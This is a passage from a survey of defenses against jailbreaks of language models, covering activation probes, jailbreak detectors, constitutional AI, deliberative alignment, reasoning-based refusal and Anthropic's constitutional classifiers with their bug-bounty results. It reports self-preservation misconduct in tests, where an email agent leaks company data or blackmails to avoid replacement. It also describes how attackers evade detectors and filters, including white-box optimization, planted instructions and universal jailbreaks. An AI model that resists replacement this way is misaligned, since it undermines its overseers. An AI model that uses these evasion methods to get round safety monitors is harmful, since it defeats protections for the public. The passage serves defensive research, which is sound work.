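A developer can also leave the activations as they are and train a probe to recognize harmful ones. Zou and colleagues trained two probes on the same data they had used for circuit breakers. The probes checked every token of the answer and stopped the model if any token looked harmful. Their thresholds were set to give about the same false refusal rate as circuit breakers. On Llama 3, attacks succeeded 32.6% of the time without a defense, 6.8% with the better probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers, averaged over five tests. This was an easy test for the probes because none of the attackers knew about them.

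Probes are attractive because they add little computation. The model computes its activations anyway, and a probe is only a tiny classifier run on them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in messages to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms are hard to avoid here because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate security work and ordinary programming questions.

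Long inputs caused the most trouble. A basic probe gives each token a score and averages the scores over the whole message:

$$f=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^{\top}x_j$$

Here *x*ⱼ is the activations for token *j*, and *w* is the probe's learned weights. Suppose ten tokens in a row score 6, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average score is above zero. In a 50-token message the average is 0.4, so the alarm goes off. If the same ten tokens are in a 5,000-token document, the average is about −0.99 and the probe misses them. Probes that learn which tokens to weight most heavily instead raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

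Training on long inputs would have increased the training cost more than tenfold, so Kramár and colleagues changed how the probe combines its scores. One new design uses only the highest token score. The design they selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, which in the example is 6 for both messages. Averaging should also make the probe less likely to react to one odd token in a long harmless document.

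The new designs fixed much of the problem with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to generalize broadly. The team trained them on short messages and multi-turn conversations, and kept long inputs, existing jailbreaks and automated attacks for testing. The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Combining the two worked better still. The probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to the language model:

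$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{allow}&\text{if }f\le\tau_1\\[2pt]\text{ask the language model}&\text{if }\tau_1<f<\tau_2\\[2pt]\text{flag}&\text{if }f\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

One such combination made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. The comparison weighted false alarms on harmless traffic most heavily, and the margins of error were wide.

None of this solved the problem of adaptive attackers. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and that jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations are still not fully handled. Google nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. This makes sense if most misuse is unsophisticated, and Nasr and colleagues also see practical value in detectors that stop opportunistic attackers. (Anthropic uses probes too, in its constitutional classifiers.)

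A monitor gives the attacker a second obstacle. *Revisiting JBShield* observes that a prompt optimized only to suppress refusal may still set off a separate detector. But an attacker who knows about the detector can optimize the prompt to both suppress refusal and evade detection, and this has proved easy for many detectors.

### A detector built without jailbreak samples

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, demonstrated this with an earlier detector called HiddenDetect. They gave a white-box attacker full knowledge of the detector and measured how often an attack both jailbroke the model and escaped detection:

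$$\text{evasion rate}=\text{attack success rate}\times(1-\text{detection rate})$$

On Llama 2, 81% of the attacks jailbroke the model and 78% did so undetected, so HiddenDetect caught only about 4% of the successful attacks. On Vicuna it caught almost none. HiddenDetect compares activations in a few chosen layers with a fixed refusal direction, so the attacker only had to make the activations in those layers look harmless.

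Their own detector, manifold trajectory kinetics (MTK), follows a prompt through all the layers. At each layer, it ranks a bank of reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. For an ordinary question, the nearest harmless prompt might rank 1st, 1st, 2nd and 1st at four successive layers. A jailbreak tends to start among harmful requests and drift toward harmless ones, so the ranks might be 14th, 9th, 3rd and 1st. A simple outlier detector, trained only on the sequences from harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences.

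MTK needs harmless prompts and plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks, so it is attack-free by the standard applied to circuit breakers. On Llama 2, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while falsely flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that look harmful. It still caught 85% of jailbreaks on Vicuna when the attacker knew how it worked. If such an attack jailbroke Vicuna 90% of the time, as the attack on HiddenDetect did, about 14% of attempts would succeed undetected.

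The 85% is a large improvement over HiddenDetect, but it needs independent testing. Ranks change in jumps, so an attacker has no smooth gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues consider it a strength that the detector is hard to optimize against directly. But the jumps can also produce gradient masking, and a learning attacker like the one that broke circuit breakers doesn't need gradients.

The false alarm rate would also be a problem on a busy service. If one message in a thousand is a jailbreak, a detector with these rates raises about 50 false alarms for every jailbreak it catches. It could still serve as the low-compute first stage of a combination like Google's, with a more accurate model checking whatever it flags.

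## Models trained on written principles

Circuit breakers and probes are trained on examples of harmful text and have to learn what the examples have in common. A developer can instead write down what a model should refuse and why, then train the model to apply those principles. Developers hope that a model that has learned the reason for a refusal will also refuse jailbreaks unlike any in its training data.

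### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced the best-known version of this idea at the AI company Anthropic. Their "constitution" was a list of 16 short principles about harm, written in plain English. Training starts with a model that people have trained only to be helpful, and in the first stage this model corrects its own answers:

1. The model answers a prompt meant to draw out something harmful, and often gives a harmful answer.
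2. The trainer picks a principle at random and asks the model to criticize its answer in that light.
3. The model rewrites the answer to fix the problem.
4. The trainer repeats the process until there are four revisions per prompt, then trains a fresh model on the revised answers.

For example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. It then criticizes its answer as an invasion of privacy and replaces it with a refusal that gives the reason.

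The second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The new model writes two answers to each prompt, and a feedback model reads both, along with one of the principles, and chooses between them. Its probabilities for the replies "A" and "B" become the training label:

$$q_A=\frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

If the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" a probability of 0.10, the label is 0.75 in favor of A. Another network learns to predict these labels, and the assistant is trained to get high scores from it. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it was almost certain of every choice, and the assistant learned to give extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 fixed this.

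Constitutional AI is an attack-trained defense. The constitution replaced human labels of which answers were harmful, but the training data still contained many attacks. Anthropic had paid people to bait a model into saying harmful things, and the first stage used 42,496 of their prompts and 140,335 imitations written by a model. Reinforcement learning added another 491,142 imitations, for a total of almost 674,000 prompts. Some of these are plain harmful requests like the wifi question, but their purpose was still to bait the model.

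This was also an easy test of generalization. Crowdworkers held new conversations with pairs of models and found the constitutional models less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm. But Bai and colleagues describe these conversations as similar to the training ones, so the inputs were new but the method of producing them was not. The workers also had instructions to prefer an explained objection to an evasive one, while the older human labels had rewarded evasion. Using more principles made no significant difference to the harmlessness of the revised answers. That is a little surprising if the principles are what make the answers less harmful, though many of the 16 principles were near-duplicates.

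### Deliberative alignment

A constitutional model trains on the results of applying the principles and never has to learn the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (Guan et al., 2024) presents a method that teaches a model the text of a safety policy. The method requires a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. OpenAI first trains this model to be helpful, using no safety data. It then adds the relevant part of the policy to the model's instructions and records the model's reasoning and answer for each prompt. A judge model with access to the policy filters out the poor examples.

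The next step is to delete the policy from the instructions and train the model on the remaining examples. The recorded reasoning still refers to the policy, which the model can no longer see, so the model has to memorize the policy. The judge then scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning.

In OpenAI's main example, a user sends an encoded request for advice on hiding payments from the police. The model decodes the request, notes that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the policy and refuses. o1, the first model trained this way, resisted more attacks on a jailbreak benchmark than GPT-4o and models from two competitors, and it refused fewer requests from a harmless set. But o1 differs from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning the policy.

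OpenAI also reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios". The announcement includes no figures for kinds of attack left out of training, such as encoded or non-English prompts, or for how many training prompts were jailbreaks. In its o1 system card, OpenAI claims more narrowly that the method improves resistance to "known jailbreaks". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thought the method would work well against everyday misuse but pointed out that attackers had designed the test jailbreaks for models that don't reason about a policy.

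### Refusing with and without reasons

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, ran a similar independent experiment that separated the reasons from the examples. Their method, Safety Chain-of-Thought, teaches an ordinary small model to start each answer by summarizing what the user wants and checking it against eight categories of harm. The harmful training requests are roughly 5,000 plain ones from the circuit breaker data, plus versions that a language model rewrote in slang and dialect and with several kinds of persuasion, including role play. The full method is therefore partly trained on attacks.

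The team also trained one version on the rewritten requests with plain refusals and another on the original requests with reasoning. The second version's training included no disguised requests, so it counts as attack-free by the standard applied to circuit breakers. Each cell in the table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded for the undefended model, rewritten examples only, reasoning only, and both together, in that order.

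| Attack | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Role play (among the rewritten examples) | 72% / 1% / 1% / 2% | 14% / 1% / 3% / 0% |
| French | 40% / 12% / 2% / 1% | 6% / 3% / 1% / 0% |
| Malayalam | 55% / 11% / 2% / 0% | 38% / 25% / 11% / 3% |
| Tamil | 26% / 1% / 1% / 0% | 34% / 23% / 6% / 2% |
| Chinese | 35% / 11% / 1% / 3% | 14% / 8% / 1% / 0% |
| PAIR | 70% / 8% / 8% / 0% | 19% / 0% / 8% / 0% |
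| GCG | 89% / 88% / 50% / 38% | 45% / 0% / 8% / 0% |

Training on examples alone worked about as well against role play as training on reasoning. Reasoning worked better against translated requests, which were in neither training set. On Llama, training on examples alone lowered the success rate of Malayalam requests from 38% to 25%, while training on reasoning without any rewritten examples lowered it to 11%. This is the best evidence here that learning reasons helps against kinds of attack left out of training. This attack-free version also kept the success rates of all 23 static attacks on Mistral at or below 5%, while circuit breakers, trained on the same harmful requests, let through 43% of the Malayalam requests.

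The automated attacks don't follow this pattern. On Llama, examples alone stopped both PAIR and GCG, while each attack succeeded 8% of the time against reasoning alone. On Mistral, GCG succeeded 38% of the time against the full method but only 8% against R2D2, which was trained on GCG. PAIR succeeded 0% of the time against the full method and 60% against R2D2. The R2D2 and undefended figures for these attacks come from Zou and colleagues' earlier tests, so the comparison is loose. None of the attacks specifically targeted the safety reasoning.

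Yang and colleagues measured usefulness with school math and a knowledge test, on which the full method lost less than three points. As with R2D2, such tests can miss false refusals. Attacks almost never succeeded against another version, trained without harmless examples, but that version scored zero on both tests.

Telling Mistral to check for harm before answering, with no additional training, lowered the success rate of role-play attacks from 72% to between 8% and 17%, depending on the instructions. Part of the benefit therefore comes from making a model use knowledge it already has. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, similarly finds that models trained on refusals rely on superficial shortcuts even when they know enough to recognize the harm. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues also use instructions alone in *Chain-of-Thought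 Driven Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation for Robust Language Models*. They have a model imagine how someone might misuse a request, plan a defense and then answer. They report almost no successful jailbreaks on their benchmarks with four large models.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) finds that a long list of explicit rules pushes models toward the shortcut of matching requests against the list. They then refuse more harmless requests and still miss dangers that the list doesn't mention. The paper reports less harm and fewer false refusals from models trained instead to reason about varied cases, much as a court uses precedents.

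Good results in a few languages also don't show that a model is safe in others. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested current open models in 59 languages and found that English results did not predict safety in the rest. Translating one set of requests made four models give unsafe answers 2.4 to 4.4 times as often, although Llama failed most often in English. OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B was among the models that refused most strongly, but it also refused 32% to 45% of the harmless requests.

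### More time to reason

If reasoning helps a model apply a policy, more reasoning might help further. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They did no adversarial training for the tasks and gave the models no information about the attacks. On the defender's side, they varied only how long the models reasoned.

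The clearest results came from tasks with an unambiguous rule. In one, a model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions. For most of these attacks, the success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. More reasoning also helped against white-box attackers who could set some of the input's embeddings directly, although attackers who could set enough of them still nearly always succeeded.

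Longer reasoning gave mixed results on requests for harmful information. It steadily improved the model's worst answers against 35 known jailbreaks. But when another language model attacked adaptively, with black-box access and up to 25 attempts per topic, it usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes more to the grading than to the defense, because the model was often answering a question that OpenAI's policy allowed. This is a fair defense of the model's obedience to the policy, but an allowed answer could still help with the original harmful purpose.

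Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the team reused successful prompts at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in twelve open models when they varied the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Alibaba's QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. It also became better at keeping a secret. Both tests gave the model an explicit rule to follow. On plain harmful requests, the longer limit made almost no difference, and Qwen3 8B refused about 70% at every limit. Wu and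 colleagues suggest that harmful requests are often ambiguous, so a model that reasons longer still has no clear rule to apply.

Reasoning may also work best alongside training on attacks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the training data. In its experiments, already robust models gained the most from extra reasoning, and light training on attacked data increased the gain. If this holds generally, reasoning is a poor substitute for attack training in models that aren't robust, but it could extend the protection from that training to new combinations of familiar elements.

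### Attacks on the reasoning itself

Reasoning gives an attacker new things to target. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that makes a model reason less, which makes it easier to fool. The attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A developer can detect it by watching for unusually short reasoning.

Letting users read a model's reasoning creates another weakness, because the model may write something harmful or secret there and then leave it out of the answer. Wu and colleagues model this with the formula for repeated attempts, treating each token as an attempt. If each token has at least a 0.01% chance of revealing something, regardless of the tokens before it, the chance of a leak is at least about 1% in 100 tokens and 80% in 16,000. Their experiments counted any malicious content in the reasoning as a failure, even when the final answer was safe. By this measure, one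 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Robustness to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across models. The damage depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a password has it once it appears in the reasoning, but a model can mention a planted instruction without following it.

Hiding the reasoning helps, but attackers may still be able to extract it. A model that uses tools while thinking can also do damage before it writes an answer. In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues add that visible safety reasoning shows attackers how the model decides what to refuse. They try to train the benefits of deliberation into the model's weights so it doesn't have to write out its reasoning.

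A reasoning model can also reason its way into complying with a harmful request without an attacker's help. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that models trained to reason about math or code started to invent innocent explanations for harmful requests, such as that the user had a legitimate purpose. Including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training data prevented this. Reasoning ability alone therefore doesn't make a model safer, and developers have to train the model to apply it to safety.

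### Good conduct in the 2026 experiments

The laboratories' 2026 work on training with written principles mostly tests how a model behaves when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026, working with Anthropic) adds a stage before the usual training on example conversations. In this stage, the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss its "model spec", a description of how it should behave and why.

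In a toy experiment, the team trained two copies of a model on the same conversations about favorite cheeses. One copy was first trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a love of American things. The first copy later preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations were identical, so the stated reasons must have determined how the models generalized from them.

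In the main test, the model manages a company's email and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by, for instance, leaking company data. With the extra stage, the rate of such misconduct fell from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3 32B. With a baseline modeled on deliberative alignment, the rate was 48% on Qwen2.5 and 14% on Qwen3, but this baseline copied only the supervised stage, not the reinforcement learning. With much more training data, it caught up on Qwen3.

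Li and colleagues also compared bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one that added detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misconduct. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its own safety policy to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

Anthropic reported similar results for its own models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Training on good responses lowered the rate of blackmail in one test from 22% to 15%, and adding the ethical reasoning behind the responses lowered it to 3%. A dataset of 3 million tokens, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, improved behavior as much as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a related experiment with models that had no safety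 training, so it doesn't measure refusal either.

These results support the general claim that teaching a model reasons generalizes further than teaching it examples. They are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because the email agent has the relevant facts and an incentive to act badly. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to disguise the request, and this kind of deception also works on well-meaning people.

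### Recognizing a disguised request

A principle protects a model only if the model recognizes that it applies. Suppose a model has to see through a disguise before its policy can lead it to refuse. Then

$$P(\text{refuse})=P(\text{recognize})\times P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{recognize}).$$

A model that recognizes 70% of disguised harmful requests and refuses 99% of those will refuse about 69% overall. Perfect knowledge of the policy would raise that by less than one percentage point. On this view, written principles shift the problem of unseen attacks to recognizing the requests, which again depends on the model having seen something similar.

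A model usually has to work out what a request means before it can give a useful answer, and reasoning lets it check that meaning against its rules. A model that can answer a question in Tamil can also summarize it in English and compare the summary with its rules, even if its safety training contained no Tamil. Yang's translation results fit this account. The experiment excluded some encodings because the small models could not read them and replied with nonsense, so there was nothing useful to block. As models learn to read more disguises, they can answer more disguised requests, but they can also recognize them.

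Zaremba and colleagues compare the policy to a law and the model to a judge, and claim only that extra time makes a better judge. The policy still has to cover the case, and the model has to know the policy and tell the user's instructions from other text. Better judgment may be enough to catch the request hidden in a foreign language, but not a project that an attacker splits into harmless questions and asks in separate conversations, because no single conversation contains the harmful request.

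## Constitutional classifiers

A developer can also use written rules to train a separate filter that reads a conversation and can stop it, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the model itself. Anthropic, which had already used written principles to train its models through constitutional AI, took this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It generated training examples from rules about allowed and forbidden content, then trained language models on them to recognize forbidden content.

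The filters are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a strategy that reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. They illustrate why this matters with a project of 50 steps, each of which must succeed. If an amateur with an unprotected model succeeds at each step 95% of the time, the whole project succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If filters lower the average chance per step to 77%, a figure derived from the results of their most successful human attacker, the project succeeds about 0.0002% of the time. Real people can go back and ask again after a failure, as the paper acknowledges, so the true effect would probably be smaller.

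### From rules to training examples

The rules, or "constitution", list what is forbidden and what is allowed. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and producing restricted chemicals. The allowed list includes school chemistry, the chemistry of cooking, and unrelated crimes such as phishing, because this filter targets only chemical weapons. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter with openly released weights, uses a similar design, with a constitution that pairs each kind of harm with legitimate contexts such as journalism and victim support. Its developers fix the rules before generating any data.

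Anthropic's team turned the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category on both lists, then writes answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. A program makes varied versions of the examples by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
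4. The team adds ordinary harmless conversations and trains the filters on the whole collection.

The third step makes constitutional classifiers an attack-trained defense. Anthropic's shorter public account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also describes rewriting the synthetic prompts in the style of known jailbreaks.

The prototype that human testers attacked also trained on automated red-teaming, in which a language model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and invents new attacks. These attacks, together with a similar number of harmless conversations about dangerous topics, usually made up less than 2% of the training examples. The team left both out of the version for the automated test because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to forbidden content. That version still trained on the jailbreak-style transformations, so both versions trained on some form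 of attack.

Even the definition of forbidden content drew on knowledge of attacks, because one of its rules described a method of attack rather than a dangerous topic. Under that rule, the filters had to block any attempt to set up coded communication with the model, whatever the hidden message was.

### Stopping an answer partway through

The first system had two filters, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answer. After every token, the answer filter estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer.

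The training labels apply only to complete answers, so the trainer has to decide what the filter should predict halfway through. If *s*ⱼ is the filter's score at token *j*, between 0 and 1, the prediction at token *t* is

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\max_{j\le t}s_j.$$

Suppose the first three scores are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3. With ω = 0, the prediction at the third token is 0.3. With ω = 1, it is 0.8, the highest score so far. Setting ω to 1 matches how the filter works in use, where one high score ends the answer. But it corrects only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable, so ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. In a check on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the finished system stopped 1.17% of attempts too late, after the user had already received something harmful.

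### Human testers, automated attacks and a public challenge

For the first human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 actively participated. They had black-box access and a description of the system's design. Each could win up to $15,000 for finding one strategy that got the model to answer ten questions about weapons. Anthropic estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

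None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine answered more than six at that level, and none answered more than five in full detail. One report had seemed to succeed completely because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter triggered.

The prototype wrongly refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. The test shows that filters can hold off skilled attackers for thousands of hours if usefulness doesn't matter.

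The team also replayed a random tenth of the testers' prompts against different combinations of defenses. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, because many testers had changed their requests so much that little harm remained. Ordinary safety training lowered this to 14%. Adding the input filter lowered it to 2%, and using both filters lowered it to 0.5%. The filters' advantage over safety training alone is more impressive because the testers had aimed these prompts at the filters.

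The automated test used smaller filters that had a longer list of allowed content and this time covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 86% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded with the filters. To measure generalization, the team built a held-out set of 5,681 attempts from techniques and transformations absent from the training data, some of them designed to get past filters. Sharma and colleagues report that the system blocked over 95% of these attempts.

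This is good evidence of protection against new methods, but it comes from a static test. The team also set the filters' thresholds to catch as many of the attacks in its jailbreak dataset as possible within limits on false refusals. Because there were only two thresholds, this probably inflated the result only slightly.

Surprisingly, the output filter caught more of the held-out attacks than of the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues point out that a new technique changes the prompt, but the answer may still resemble answers in the training data. This agrees with the argument behind circuit breakers that harmful outputs vary less than the requests that produce them. Sharma and colleagues also suspect that many of the held-out techniques made the model's answers worse, which made them look more suspicious.

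In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got it to answer at least one spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. Participants had an automatic grader that told them whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have. But they had only a week, and a real attacker could keep trying for longer.

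The filters in the automated test added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The filters interfered more with chemistry. In 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, the model itself refused 3.6% and the filters blocked a further 3.4%. The filters also blocked 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so the problem should shrink as models improve.

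### Reading both halves of the exchange

Further testing by Anthropic found two classes of attack that got past the first system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacks and a redesigned system. The underlying weakness was that the input filter checked only the question and the output filter checked only the answer. An instruction to heat something for two hours might be part of a soup recipe or of instructions for making something dangerous, and a filter that checks only the answer may be unable to distinguish the two.

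Such attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of hard science questions correctly without an attack, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

Their solution, the exchange classifier, reads the prompt first, then reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it. The team used the ordinary input filter without special training, so any improvement came from giving it more to read, not from training it on more attacks. But a larger filter now had to process every answer, which raised the compute needed for filtering by 50%.

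### The two-stage cascade

To cut the cost of filtering, the team built a cascade much like Google's combination of a probe and a language model. A cheap filter reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of the two filters and *f* is the share of traffic that the first passes on, the average cost is

$$C=C_1+f\,C_2.$$

In the first version, the small filter used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Average compute was therefore roughly 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 of what running the large filter on everything would use. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4.

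The second filter corrects the first filter's false alarms, so a false alarm uses some extra computation but doesn't refuse anyone. The developer can therefore make the first filter very sensitive. The second filter can't correct harmful prompts that the first one misses, however. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study of such systems, that an attacker who gets a prompt past the weak first filter never has to face the strong second one.

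### A probe with averaged scores

In the final system, a probe on the protected model's activations replaces the small filter and uses much less compute. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

The probe gives each token a score, using activations from every layer, and during training it averages the scores over the last *M* = 16 tokens:

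$$\bar z_t=\frac1M\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\big(w^{\top}\psi_{t-k}+b\big)$$

Here *ψ* holds the activations for a token, and *w* and *b* are the probe's learned parameters. Suppose the alarm threshold is zero. If one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −2, the average is about −1.4 and there is no alarm. If all 16 score 1, the average is 1 and the alarm goes off. A single odd word therefore doesn't trigger the alarm, but a sustained harmful passage does. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

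The training loss also has to deal with conversations that start harmlessly. Two conversations might open with the same chemistry question, after which one turns to weapons and the other doesn't. The first has the label "harmful" and the second "harmless", so an ordinary loss would teach the probe to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each position by

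$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{j}e^{\bar z_{j}}}.$$

A position with an average score of 3 counts about 400 times as much in the loss as one with a score of −3. The innocent opening therefore barely affects the loss, and the probe can learn that it is harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate when a single alarm can end a conversation.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers (people hired or invited to attack the system), none of whose exchanges had been used in training. The best probe, which read all the layers, let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the small filter from the cascade and almost as well as the large one when all of them were set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other filters.

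The test shows that the probe learned more than the habits of particular attackers. It is weaker evidence that the probe can stop new methods, because different people often find similar attacks and none of these attackers was trying to fool this probe. The team also counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared, so the true rate of successful attacks may be higher than 1.4%.

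Averaging the probe's score with the large filter's worked better than either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them on. For those, the system calculates

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{filter}}.$$

If the probe scores an exchange 2 and the filter scores it −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a low filter score can outweigh a moderately high probe score. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%.

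### Comparing the vulnerability counts

Anthropic paid human testers to attack four versions of the system with eight weapons questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets the system to answer at least six of the eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table shows 95% ranges for the underlying rate, calculated from the counts.

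| System and protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | Filtering cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 (10 to 32) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier, Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1 to 32) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade, Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (3 to 21) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
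| Final system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate, but a single event says very little about a rate. If the expected number of vulnerabilities is μ and they occur independently, the chance of finding none is *e*^(−μ) and the chance of finding exactly one is μ*e*^(−μ). The lower end of the 95% range is the μ at which finding one or more has a chance of only 2.5%, and the upper end is the μ at which finding one or fewer does:

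$$1-e^{-\mu}=0.025\;\Rightarrow\;\mu\approx0.03,\qquad e^{-\mu}(1+\mu)=0.025\;\Rightarrow\;\mu\approx5.6.$$

Finding one vulnerability is consistent with an expected number anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. At the cascade's rate, they would produce one or none almost half the time, so there is no real evidence that the final system is more robust than the cascade.

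The evidence for the new approach is stronger when all three newer systems are combined. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the newer systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the old one. If the true rates were equal, a split this favorable to the newer systems would occur a little under 5% of the time. This calculation is optimistic because it treats queries as independent, and a tester may send thousands of them while refining one idea.

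The conditions also changed between campaigns. The protected models differed, though Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little because the filters provide most of the protection. For the last two systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000, and gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have made attacks easier to find. But the team also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged testers from reporting attacks that would have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities.

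Whether testers found a universal jailbreak against the final system depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues mostly require answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail. By this standard, testers found four against the old system, after an average of 27 hours, one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the cascade or the final system. But Cunningham and colleagues first define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions. The final system's one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, seems to meet that definition.

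According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result of zero for that system therefore depended on who attacked it and how hard they tried. The final system's result of zero calls for the same caution, especially since its testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours, less than half the time participants spent in the public challenge. Outside attacks on deployed Claude models are a further test.

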